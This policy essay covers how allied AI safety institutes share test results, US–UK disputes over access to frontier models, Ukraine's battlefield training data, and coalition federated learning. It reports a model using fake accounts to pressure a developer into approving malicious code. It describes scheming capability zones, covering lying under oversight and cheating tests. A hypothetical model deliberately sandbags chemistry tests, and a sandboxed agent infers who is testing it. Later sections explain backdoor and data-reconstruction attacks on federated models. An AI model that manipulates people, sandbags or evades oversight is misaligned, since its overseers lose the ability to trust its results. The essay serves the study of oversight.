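*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists the members of the international network of AI safety institutes as Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the European Union's AI Office. In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta had published the weights, so each institute could run its own copy. A later round, in 2025, covered AI agents. The institutes wanted to compare their methods more than the models, and they found that small differences in how they ran a test could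 change the score.

The number of attempts is an easy example. Imagine a model that has a 20 per cent chance of solving a hacking problem each time it tries. A British tester who allows one attempt at each of many such problems will report a success rate of about 20 per cent. An American tester who allows ten attempts, and counts a problem as solved if any of them works, will report:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

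Both testers did their work properly, and both scores are useful. The first score is closer to what a casual user would experience, and the second to what a patient attacker could achieve. A minister who saw only the two percentages might think one of the institutes was incompetent.

Testers who agree on what a model did can still disagree about what it means. In October 2026 the British institute and Anthropic both found that Claude Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than any other model they had tested. In one British test it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but the institute and the company differed over whether this was because training had improved or the models recognised that they were being tested.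 If the models recognised the test, their good behaviour in it is weak evidence of how they will behave in use. Sharing the results does not resolve this disagreement, and a second government would need access to the model to investigate the cause.

### Sorting warnings into zones

In a December 2024 paper, Pistillo and Stix of the British testing organisation Apollo Research tried to settle who should be told about a dangerous ability and when. They complained that companies usually described such abilities in whatever detail they liked and only on the day of release, when it was too late for anyone else to prepare.

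Pistillo and Stix's solution starts from "precursory capabilities", simpler skills that a model needs before it can do the dangerous thing. They arrange these skills in zones that lead up to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their example is scheming, in which a model secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the early zones, a model can reason about itself and understand that others can affect it. Further along, it can reason that it is less likely to achieve its goals if people discover them. Later still, it can lie about its abilities, first under ordinary oversight and then under strong oversight. In the last zone, it can cheat on tests without anyone noticing.

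The developer would report each skill to a government institute when it discovered the skill, not when it released the model. The institute would protect the information more strictly as the skill approached the red line, and would warn foreign institutes that could keep it safe.

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model on chemistry questions. The model answers well until it reads in a memo that a high score will delay its release. It then starts getting questions wrong, and its written reasoning shows that this is deliberate. Researchers call this sandbagging. The table lists a milder finding, this one, and a more serious one, in that order. The levels of protection are illustrative, since Pistillo and Stix do not assign a fixed classification to each zone.

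| What the company finds | How the American institute might protect it | What the British institute might receive |
|---|---|---|
| The model understands that people can restrict it | As confidential business information | The full report |
| The model hides its abilities in a test | As controlled or classified information, for cleared staff | The full report if its staff have the right clearance, otherwise a summary |
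| The model hides its abilities even under strong oversight | At a higher classification, perhaps in a special programme with its own list of readers | A short warning, unless Washington adds British officials to the list |

In the sandbagging case, the company would tell the American institute within days. Officials there might mark the report "REL TO AISI", a label that Pistillo and Stix modelled on existing American markings such as "REL TO FVEY", which allows release to the Five Eyes. Cleared staff at allied institutes who needed the information could then read it. For everyone else, the Americans could write a "tearline", a passage that gives the substance of a secret report without its sources. In it, they might warn that some new models deliberately fail chemistry tests and suggest how to check for this, without naming the company.

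The scheme has the advantage of using rules that intelligence services already follow, and it would give allies time to act. For example, the British institute could recheck its chemistry results on other models before the new one reached the public.

The scheme restricts information most tightly when allies need it most. A British tester with only a tearline would know that a model somewhere can sandbag but could not examine it. The company also has to notice a skill before it can report it, and a model in the last zone is by definition good at hiding its skills.

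Pistillo and Stix also describe the institutes as neutral because they don't compete with the companies, but the institutes are not neutral between countries. Pistillo and Stix recommend that a company report to "an AISI", which leaves open whether an American company should tell Washington first, and whether Washington may then delay a report to London. That became the point in dispute in September 2026.

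### From Mythos to Mythos 5.1

Britain seemed well placed that spring to test unreleased American models. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April but kept it from the public, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, reporting that Mythos was much better than earlier models at simulated cyberattacks with many steps.

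Two people told CNBC that after the June ban on foreign users, the Trump administration began dictating which companies and organisations could have the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, July 2026). A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to "a set of US organisations" but not to the British institute. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), published on 9 September. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office replied only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely"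 with Anthropic and others.

OpenAI, by contrast, let the institute test its new Astra model, which it released on 3 September and rated as having a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. In the same week, British testers had access to one American company's most advanced model but not the other's.

On 22 September President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations. The same day Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described Claude Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the institute.

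The likely explanation, which Politico reported on 24 September, is that the White House wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the American government had tested them. Stan (2026) adds in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. The same month, the two governments announced a partnership on AI for defence.

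On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the restriction and that companies could again give Britain early access. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays the newspaper's claim that the reversal covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The September reports had named only Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is unclear whether Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but an American owner, had ever stopped sharing.

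### Whether Washington asked or ordered

Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, but Stan writes that it "asked" them to, as does Reuters in a story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). "Asked" is better supported because Politico's original report relied on a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. When access returned, Reuters again described the earlier decision as a request, in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

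The difference between an order and a request matters because an order needs a legal basis and can be disputed by the company or an ally, while a request needs neither a law nor a published text. But Anthropic had received an export order only three months earlier, so it had good reason to take a request seriously. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) cites Politico as saying that the companies did not object.

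The timing is also uncertain. Kommersant dates the White House decision to late September, and both Kommersant and Butcher say Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5.1 as a result. But Anthropic had already released that model without British testing about three weeks before Politico's story. Officials may have made the request earlier than Kommersant reports, or Anthropic may have held the model back after its own discussions with the government. Anthropic's wording at the time suggests such discussions were under way.

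The senior official told Politico that American testing first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, either American agencies finished testing Astra before the British tested it, or officials did not apply the policy to every company. Neither the White House nor the companies have said which is true.

### The reasons on each side

The official said American testers came first because the developers are American companies and because the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners. The second reason is stronger, since a model that excels at finding software flaws may find some in American networks, and officials would want to fix them before more people could discover them. Reuters linked the request to a series of incidents that had made the White House more worried about cybersecurity.

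That is a reason to delay British testing rather than prevent it. But even a delay can deprive Britain of much of the benefit. If a company has four weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and American agencies take three, the British have one week to test the model and persuade the company to fix any problems they find. If the Americans take all four, the British can't test the model until it is already in use.

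Security also doesn't fully explain why Britain had to wait. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, and its testers had handled the first Mythos model that April without any publicly known leak. Trump's own objection was political. According to Kommersant, he said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Burnham had told the United Nations that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek common safety standards, while Trump argued that American developers should largely police themselves. The administration could therefore see the institute as part of a campaign for rules it did not want.

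The British case starts with the same fear of cyberattack, because attackers will use these models against British ministries and hospitals whichever country tests them first. The government also planned to use frontier models to protect its own departments, so it needs to know how they fail. A second team of testers may also find problems that the first one missed. The institute has broken every system it has tested, which supports this argument, but that record does not show how many of the weaknesses American testers had already found.

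These interests are compatible, since a developer that repairs a safeguard after a British test protects Americans too. American officials could protect their own networks first by sharing a model with both institutes on the same day and asking the British to keep their findings secret for an agreed period.

### What Britain offers in return

Britain's main contribution is expertise. According to Stan, Bloomberg calls the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. It can test a difficult model quickly, and it gives companies free advice from people who are good at breaking safeguards. It also publishes much of what it learns, including findings that improve testing itself. In one experiment, described in April 2026, it ran an open-source AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment meant to hide where the agent was. The agent still worked out the institute's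 name and the identity of one of the people running it. That finding is useful to anyone who tests agents, including testers in Washington.

This expertise helped the institute get access to the companies' models, though the companies had to agree to each test. The White House still asked them to withhold access, even though the institute was no less skilled in September than in April.

The Telegraph credited the restored access to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The institute's expertise may have helped indirectly, since he could presumably cite its work. But the administration was also changing its position on safety. On 9 October, two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters treated the decision on Britain as another sign of a softer approach. The White House and the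 companies did not immediately comment, so outsiders cannot tell how much Narayan achieved or what he offered.

The two governments have not published any terms. The reversal reportedly lets companies share models with Britain without displeasing the administration, but sharing is still voluntary, as it was before, and there is no public information on how long the reversal will last. Britain now knows that Washington can interrupt its access with a request.

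### The letter of 29 November

The institute's directors gave their latest view in a four-page letter to Burnham, which the government published on 30 November. De Zoete and Burnikell's (2026) *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* warns that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. The directors "remain highly uncertain" but believe that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They write that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

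Burnham read two passages from the letter to a parliamentary committee, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Neither passage mentions access to American models. Burnham told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

He also proposed four principles for the G20: human control of AI, transparency about its risks, independent verification of developers' safety work, and a commitment to use the technology for good. Outside experts would do the verification, perhaps from inside the laboratories. Liam Byrne, the MP who had asked about AI, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's published report. Burnham said he had been talking to leading companies, including Anthropic, and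 that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene.

If other governments adopted the third principle, British testers would have a stronger claim to access. But most of the laboratories they would need to enter are in the United States, so their access would still depend on American consent.

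## Ukraine's battlefield data and its British users

Ukraine shares training data with British companies, even though the two countries have no mutual defence treaty. This sharing goes deeper than NATO's, which provides its members with formats and outputs. Britain and Ukraine signed a security agreement in January 2024 and a hundred-year partnership a year later, according to a UK government joint statement. Neither obliges British troops to fight for Ukraine. In the UK government's *UK-Ukraine 100 Year Partnership Declaration* (2025), the two countries agreed to exchange practical experience, equipment and training, and to produce weapons together.

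### Five million labelled frames

Ukrainian drones film the front with daylight and thermal cameras, and much of the footage reaches DELTA, the battle management system of Ukraine's armed forces. The team behind DELTA also built Avengers AI Labs, a platform for training AI models on this material. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the platform holds 5 million annotated frames, and the ministry keeps adding more. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry, Shahed attack drones and reconnaissance drones. The platform also has sensor data covering more than 6 million object detections, according to YAC News' *British defence firms get access to Ukraine's Avengers Labs* (2026).

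A person or a program usually annotates a frame by drawing a box around each object and recording what it is. The ministry does not appear to have explained who labels the frames or how it checks the labels. If an annotator mistakes a wooden decoy for a howitzer, a model can learn the mistake, and a test based on the same labels will count the model's wrong answer as right. If an older model produced some of the 6 million detections, a new model trained on them could learn its errors too.

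Labels are much scarcer than footage. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported in June that Enabled Intelligence, an American company, was to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of video from the war. At 25 frames a second, that is about 45 billion frames, or 9,000 times as many as Avengers Labs has annotated. Most would be nearly identical to the frame before, and a developer would still need to find and label the useful ones.

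Ukraine also has a narrower platform, Brave1 Dataroom, which runs on Palantir's software. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence set it up for Ukrainian companies that build drones to intercept other drones, and supplied it with visual and thermal images of aerial targets. More than 100 companies use it, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

### Training inside the platform

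The Ukrainian cabinet set the rules for access in Resolution No. 310 on 12 March 2026. *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, by the law firm Asters, describes the procedure. A company writes to the defence ministry with details of its business and proof that it has no links to Russia. The ministry has 30 days to review the proposal. If it approves, the two sides sign an agreement covering where and for how long the company may use the platform, how the ministry will monitor it, and who is liable if the company breaks the terms.

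The company then trains and tests its model on the platform without receiving the data. The resolution forbids direct access that would let a user extract, copy or pass on the footage. When the ministry opened the platform to British companies, it repeated this ban and ruled out any download or transfer, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform*. It is unclear whether engineers may view individual frames, which is often the quickest way to find out why a model made a mistake.

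These restrictions protect the footage better than a promise of secrecy would, but some of it could still leak. A trained model has to leave the platform before it can run on a drone, and it may have memorised some of the footage.

A British company may find it harder to take its model out of Ukraine than to join the project. Under the resolution, AI models developed in the project count as military goods, which the ministry may export with a permit from Ukraine's export control service. Asters concludes that moving them abroad remains subject to export control. A British company might therefore need Ukraine's permission to take home a model it had designed itself. British companies must also wait for Ukrainian export clearance before they can start, which the ministry expects to take a few weeks. Neither government has explained whether this clearance also covers the trained weights.

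There is also no public rule on who owns the finished model. Asters lists the points that every access agreement must settle, and ownership of the weights is not among them. Since July, the ministry has been able to license out Ukrainian state-owned intellectual property, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). That procedure could cover the state's own software, but it doesn't determine who owns what a foreign company's model has learned from Ukrainian secrets. Individual agreements may settle that question in private.

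### The August declaration and the September competition

President Volodymyr Zelensky and Burnham signed the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. The two governments agreed to develop models together, build secure ways to share data and computing power, and carry out "joint assurance". Companies would work on military problems that both sides had chosen, and universities would study autonomy, cyber security and synthetic data. The governments also agreed to respect each country's sovereignty over its data, and to share the results with trusted allies only if both agreed. This last condition resembles originator control, but the declaration is not legally binding.

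The British government made the deal sound more generous than its later terms were. *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, announced access to the Avengers "database" and promised British researchers the chance to "plug and play". A month later, the Ukrainian ministry made clear that the researchers would have to work inside its platform.

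That announcement came on 25 September, when Britain's Ministry of Defence invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the data. Its Rapid AI Delivery Task Force runs the competition. The ministry is most interested in systems that keep working when the enemy jams communications or satellite navigation, including swarms of drones that a few operators can direct.

Under Ukraine's own conditions, an applicant must not have owners or managers with ties to Russia, own businesses there, be under Ukrainian or international sanctions, or operate in occupied territory. Ukraine uses these conditions to check whether it can trust a company politically and with secrets, while the British competition is presumably meant to assess how capable the company is. The two governments do not appear to have named any winners by early December.

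They have also not published what British companies will pay, how anyone will test the resulting models, or what error rate would be too high for use in combat. "Joint assurance" could mean that Ukrainian and British testers run trials together, or only exchange reports. The leaders promised further arrangements "within the next few months", which may settle some of this. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, argue that Britain needs mandatory testing and more openness about how it uses military AI, or its investment could undermine the security it is meant to provide.

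### What Ukraine gets in return

Officially, Ukraine gets help from British universities, researchers and technology companies. Three British start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, are already taking part in two pilot projects. One uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect intruders. The other is exploring low-power AI chips for drones and robots. A defence source told Janes that more projects were planned.

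Britain will install the cable sensors at one of its own defence sites first, so the most advanced pilot will initially benefit Britain more than Ukraine. The chips could matter more to Ukraine if they work, because a drone with a low-power chip can fly longer or carry more. No published term requires a British company to give Ukraine the model it trains on Ukrainian data, although the access agreements may include such a requirement.

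DroneXL (2026) argues that Britain is giving more than research in return. Shortly before the signing, Burnham announced that the missile manufacturer MBDA could release classified information about the British components of SCALP, a long-range missile. Ukraine would value that information, but the UK Defence Journal describes the decision as separate from the AI agreement, and neither government has called it part of the exchange. DroneXL's reading is plausible, since leaders often settle several matters on one visit, but the timing is the only public evidence for it.

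### Terms for other countries and companies

Ukraine had already shared data from the war with allies. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, explains that in September Ukraine also began giving access to the system it uses to train its own models. The terms that are public vary by user.

| User | What it gets | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
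| Ukrainian companies | Training and testing on Avengers Labs | Free and non-exclusive, with no copying of footage |
| Up to 12 British companies | Training and testing on Avengers Labs | Selection by Britain, export clearance by Ukraine, no download |
| Denmark | Planned access to Avengers Labs | A letter of intent, without detailed terms |

More than 30 Ukrainian companies were using Avengers Labs by late September. *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access* (Singsit, 2026) reports that Denmark signed its letter of intent in November, less than three months after Britain's agreement.

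An earlier British agreement seems to have allowed data to leave Ukraine. In June 2025, the two governments agreed to feed "technology data sets" from the front into British production lines, according to ASDNews' *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK* (2025). British companies wanted that data to build drones that already worked in Ukraine. The footage in Avengers Labs shows what Ukrainian forces can see and what they attack, which may be why Ukraine guards it more closely.

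Under Resolution No. 310, Ukraine can also give foreign defence ministries access through a treaty or a separate agreement. The resolution excludes Russia, states with serious weaknesses in their money-laundering controls, states under certain EU arms restrictions and offshore financial centres. Like Washington's chip rule of November 2026, it identifies the countries that cannot be trusted without ranking the others. Countries that aren't excluded, such as Denmark, still have to negotiate access.

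### Why Ukraine shares what richer allies guard

Ukraine needs better drones now. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its defence minister, told the *Financial Times* in January that allies would be able to train models on Ukraine's combat data, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine to Share Battlefield Data to Allies, Fueling AI-Driven and Defense Systems*. When the cabinet approved the plan in March, he explained that "we must defeat russia in every technological cycle" and that he expected partners' work to speed up the development of autonomous systems for the front, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. A country at peace can keep its recordings secret for years with little visible harm, but if Ukraine did so, fewer engineers would be working on problems that kill its soldiers.

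The data also give Ukraine something to bargain with. Ukraine relies on its partners for money and weapons, but they can't easily reproduce its footage in peacetime trials. Foreign governments and companies had been asking for the data before Ukraine opened access, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Because each permission is non-exclusive and the footage stays on the platform, Ukraine can offer the same data to Britain in August and to Denmark in November. If it had handed over copies, it would have had less to offer next time and couldn't have been sure who else had them.

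The data lose value quickly, which makes hoarding them less attractive. CUAS Hub reports that drone designs at the front change every six weeks. About 15 weeks passed between the signing in Kyiv and early December, enough time for two such changes, so a detector trained on August's drone images could already be outdated. Tanks and howitzers change more slowly, so images of them should stay useful for longer, though crews alter a tank's outline when they weld cages onto it.

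Ukraine also keeps influence over its partners because it can stop a company from retraining its model on new footage. A British drone would still fly after such a decision, but it would get worse at recognising whatever the Russians had changed since.

### The American pause of March 2025

Ukraine had itself suddenly lost access to American aid and intelligence. After Zelensky and President Trump quarrelled in the White House on 28 February 2025, the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine. On 5 March, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed that the United States had also paused intelligence sharing. Washington lifted both measures on 11 March, after Ukraine agreed at talks in Saudi Arabia to an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

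The pause affected commercial satellite images as well as secret reports. The satellite company Maxar confirmed that the American government had suspended Ukrainian accounts on a service that supplies these images. France said it would keep providing its own intelligence, but originator control prevented allies from filling the gap with American reports without American permission.

The pause's effects on the fighting are harder to establish. During the same days, Russian forces retook much of the territory that Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region, including the town of Sudzha, and some Ukrainian officers blamed the pause. But the Russians had already been gaining ground there, and the public evidence doesn't show how much of their advance was due to Ukraine's loss of intelligence rather than the strength of the Russian attack. A week was also too short to show what a permanent cut would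 do.

The pause is much clearer evidence about political trust. The United States withheld intelligence to pressure Ukraine over peace talks, and restored it once Ukraine agreed to the ceasefire proposal. It had no new reason to think that Ukraine leaked secrets or misread satellite images. A recipient can therefore lose access for political reasons even if it guards every secret.

Cole and Wilkinson report similar worries in Westminster, where there are "kill switch" anxieties about American technology and some policymakers fear relying more on an untrustworthy ally. Narayan, the AI minister, has presented the Ukrainian partnership as a way to strengthen Britain's sovereign capability. The partnership would give British companies data that Washington does not control, but would also make them depend on a second government, Ukraine's, which is fighting for its survival.

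### People in the footage, later uses and other fronts

Much of the footage shows people under attack. UNITED24 Media describes clips of a soldier jumping and a driver swerving to avoid a drone. None of these people agreed to be used as training data, and some presumably died moments later. The Ukrainian ministry says it anonymises the data and delays its release to avoid endangering troops who are still fighting. The delay protects Ukrainian units well, because a position from last month is of little use to an enemy. Anonymisation gives the people in the footage less protection. The ministry can remove names and coordinates and blur faces, but it can't remove the way a frightened person runs, because developers want models to learn from it.

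A second worry is that governments will use the technology outside the war. The British government already wants the cable sensors to protect military bases from "protestors" as well as spies, and suggests that prisons, airports and railways could use them later. A sensor that detects footsteps near a fence is far less alarming than a drone that chooses targets, but the example shows how quickly data from a war can end up in domestic policing.

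The British and Ukrainian governments say they must both respect national laws, export controls and Ukraine's sovereignty over its data. Ukraine can also limit where and for how long a company uses the platform. These safeguards could work if the contracts clearly state the allowed uses of the finished model. No such list is public, and Ukraine would find it hard to check what a British police force was running years later.

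Models trained on one front may also fail on another. A detector trained mainly on images of Ukrainian fields and tree lines could struggle in a desert or a large city. It may also recognize tanks without being able to tell Russian ones from Ukrainian ones, since both armies use Soviet designs. Ukraine's ministry points out that it updates the data continuously, which helps with new equipment and changing seasons but does not add data from new places.

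The objection that a model trained in Ukraine may not work elsewhere is weaker for Britain than it first appears. British troops are stationed in Estonia to deter the Russian army, which Ukraine's cameras have been filming, and the terrain there is more like northern Ukraine than a desert. A British company could reasonably start with a model trained in Ukraine and retrain it on images from Estonia. For a war in the Pacific, it would need far more new data, and good results from Avengers Labs would be little guide to how well the model would work there.

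### The missing measure of improvement

Neither government has published measurements of how much a model improved after an outside company trained it on Avengers Labs. The best-known figure is for Ukraine's own detection system, which was trained on the dataset and now processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The Ukrainian ministry says the system detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time.

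That figure has no baseline, so it can't show how much the battlefield data helped. It is unclear how the ministry counted "all" targets, since nobody can count the ones that neither the system nor a person noticed. The figure also leaves out false alarms. If the system raised only one per video, officers would receive more than 3,000 a day.

A false alarm matters more in some uses than in others. The ministry describes two common uses. In the first, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, so a person has at least looked at the target. In the second, the drone enters an area, finds a target itself and acts on it, so a false alarm could kill someone. Cole and Wilkinson mention a fully autonomous Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in the war.

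The ministry also says that AI tools built on the data have cut the time analysts spend searching images for targets by up to 90 per cent, and that three products from the platform are in use at the front. It is the only source for both claims. Even half that time saving would be a large benefit, but the figure doesn't measure how often the analysts are right. The use of the products at the front shows that Ukrainian units found them worthwhile.

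To test fairly whether the Ukrainian frames help, a company could train one copy of its model on ordinary images and another on the same images plus the frames, then try both on recent flights that neither had seen. It would have to keep whole flights out of the training set, because shuffling single frames would put nearly identical images from one video in both training and testing, and the model could score well by recognising a field it had already seen. The company would then report each copy's missed targets and false alarms. It could do all this without taking any frames off the platform, and publishing only the difference between the two scores would reveal very little to Russia.

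## Training across a coalition without pooling the data

Ukraine holds all the footage in Avengers Labs, so it can keep the data at home and make foreign companies bring their models to it. That doesn't work when several allies each hold part of the data and none will share it. From 2016 to 2021, the United States and Britain funded research on this problem through the Distributed Analytics and Information Sciences International Technology Alliance (DAIS ITA). The US Army Research Laboratory and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory worked with universities and companies led by IBM. According to DAIS ITA's *Final Report* (2022), about 70 researchers and 36 doctoral students took part.

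Much of their work concerned federated learning, in which partners train one model together by exchanging what each copy has learned instead of its training data. This lets the partners reach joint model integration on the six-level scale without sharing training data.

### Three partners in one peacekeeping area

The programme's scenario involves forces from the United States, Britain and an invented country, Kish. *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2019) describes a peacekeeping operation in which partners patrol neighbouring areas. Each force records different people, vehicles and streets, so a model trained on all the recordings should recognise more than a model trained on one force's.

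Satellite links in the field may be too slow to pool the recordings. Raw files can also reveal secrets about the sensors, a risk that a country might accept with one ally but not with another.

The partners' recordings would also be hard to combine. *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) notes that partners may store images at different resolutions and use different names for the same object. It proposes software that writes its own conversion rules, for example to rename one partner's labels to match a common list.

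### From selected data to fused models

In the simplest arrangement, partners send training data to whichever of them has enough computing power, and a program called a data curator decides what to accept. The curator can refuse data from a partner whose trust score is too low, and can set the threshold separately for each label. For example, it could accept Kish's pictures of lorries but refuse its pictures of missile launchers. It also estimates the data's quality (how close they are to the truth) and value (how much they would change the model's decisions).

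Verma and colleagues derive a rule for when a partner gains from accepting data:

*Q*<sub>new</sub>(1 − *ν*<sub>new</sub>) > *Q*<sub>old</sub>(1 − *ν*<sub>old</sub>)

Here *Q* is the number of distinct samples and *ν* the share that are wrong. Suppose partner A has 8,000 samples, 5 per cent of them wrong, and partner B offers 2,000 new ones, 30 per cent of them wrong. A's correct samples would rise from 7,600 to 9,000, so the rule favours accepting them, although the share of errors would double to 10 per cent. The researchers warn that the rule holds only when errors are rare. The rule would also mislead A if B's 600 errors all concerned the same launcher, because the model would learn a consistent mistake.

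For partners that won't release raw files, the programme developed ways to condense a large dataset into a small, less revealing summary that a model can still learn from. In DAIS ITA's *One Shot Federation for Coalition Model Sharing*, each partner describes the statistical distribution of its data, and a server generates artificial samples from the description. The partners don't have to be online at the same time, which helps when battlefield networks are unreliable.

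Each partner can train a model on its own data and share only the model. A server can average models that have the same structure, or the partners can pass one model along, each training it on their own data in turn. If the partners' data barely overlap, engineers can keep the models separate and add a selector that chooses between them for each input. The selector has to detect when an input falls outside the range of each partner's training data, which is fairly easy for measurements such as voltage and current but much harder for raw images.

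### Federated averaging

The usual way to combine models is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues published in 2017. It works in rounds:

1. A server sends every partner the same model.
2. Each partner trains its copy on its own data, which changes the model's weights, or parameters.
3. Each partner returns its new parameters and the number of samples it used.
4. The server averages the parameters, giving more weight to partners with more data, and sends out the result for the next round.

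If partner *k* has *n<sub>k</sub>* samples and arrives at the value *w<sub>k</sub>* for some parameter, the shared value is:

*w* = (*n*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> + … + *n<sub>K</sub>w<sub>K</sub>*) / (*n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub> + … + *n<sub>K</sub>*)

Suppose partner A trains on 8,000 samples and gets a value of 1.0 for one parameter, while partner B trains on 2,000 and gets 2.0. The shared value is (8,000 × 1.0 + 2,000 × 2.0) / 10,000 = 1.2. The server does the same for every other parameter, and a large model has billions of them.

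### Giving a less trusted partner less weight

If B is less trusted, the server can count B's data at half weight, as if B had only 1,000 samples. The shared parameter becomes (8,000 × 1.0 + 1,000 × 2.0) / 9,000, or about 1.11. B's share of the total weight falls from 20 per cent to 11 per cent.

This discount protects the coalition fairly well against carelessness. If B's analysts label badly, their mistakes move the shared model only a little over half as far as they would without the discount. The discount does much less against sabotage, because a partner that knows its discount can cancel it. B could send 2.8 instead of 2.0 and bring the average back to 1.2. It could also claim to have 4,000 samples, and the server cannot check that claim without seeing the samples.

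The discount does harm if B alone has seen a new threat, such as a drone that has so far appeared only in its area. B's 2,000 samples then contain all the coalition's evidence about that drone, and the server has halved their weight. The shared model may keep failing to detect the drone in A's area until A has lost enough vehicles to collect its own examples.

A can't easily check whether B is right because A has no pictures of the drone to test the model on. The programme's curator judges quality partly by whether new data agree with data it has already accepted, so accurate but unexpected data may fail that check just as deliberately false data would. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) replaces the fixed discount with a trust score that changes each round, based on the direction and size of a partner's update and its effect on test results. This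 is fairer to a partner with a good record, but B would still get no credit for finding the new drone if the test set doesn't include it. The coalition would probably do better to ask B for a few dozen of the pictures and have analysts look at them.

### What an update can reveal

Sensitive information can leak even when each country keeps its data at home. Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Pilots to Production* that updates, performance figures and a model's outputs can all reveal it.

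One attack reconstructs training data from an update. The attacker needs the model that B started with and the changes B sent back. The attacker starts with a random image, calculates the changes that image would have caused, and adjusts it until the calculated changes match the real ones. The result can resemble one of B's training images. The attack works best when the update comes from only a few images.

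Another attack, membership inference, tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Models often make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. Suppose an enemy navy has recorded one of its own submarines passing through a strait one night. If the coalition's model classifies that recording with the confidence typical of its training data, the enemy has reason to suspect that somebody was listening in the strait that night.

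Partners can defend against membership inference as a group. In *United We Defend* (2026), a coordinator decides which classes of data each member trains on in each round and how the members add noise. Participants outside the group train as usual. The method is mainly for participants that already have a relationship, so a few close allies could use it inside a larger coalition that they trust less.

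### How a partner could corrupt the model

A dishonest partner can also use its updates to plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that appears only with certain inputs. It might adjust its parameters so that the shared model classifies any lorry with a particular mark on its roof as civilian. The model would still do well in ordinary tests because none of the test lorries would have the mark. An enemy that had broken into a partner's network could send the same update.

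DAIS ITA researchers showed that one participant could introduce such targeted errors while hiding the attack. They also developed a defence that keeps only the largest changes in each update and caps their size. This limits how far any partner can move the model, including an honest partner with surprising information, so the defence has some of the same drawback as the trust discount.

### Masks, noise and protected hardware

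*Secure aggregation* lets a server calculate the average without seeing any partner's update. In the earlier example, A's weighted parameter is 8,000 and B's is 4,000. A and B agree on a secret random number, say 5,317, which A adds to its value and B subtracts from its own. The server receives 13,317 and −1,317, neither of which reveals anything useful alone. It adds them to get 12,000, then divides by the 10,000 samples to get the average, 1.2.

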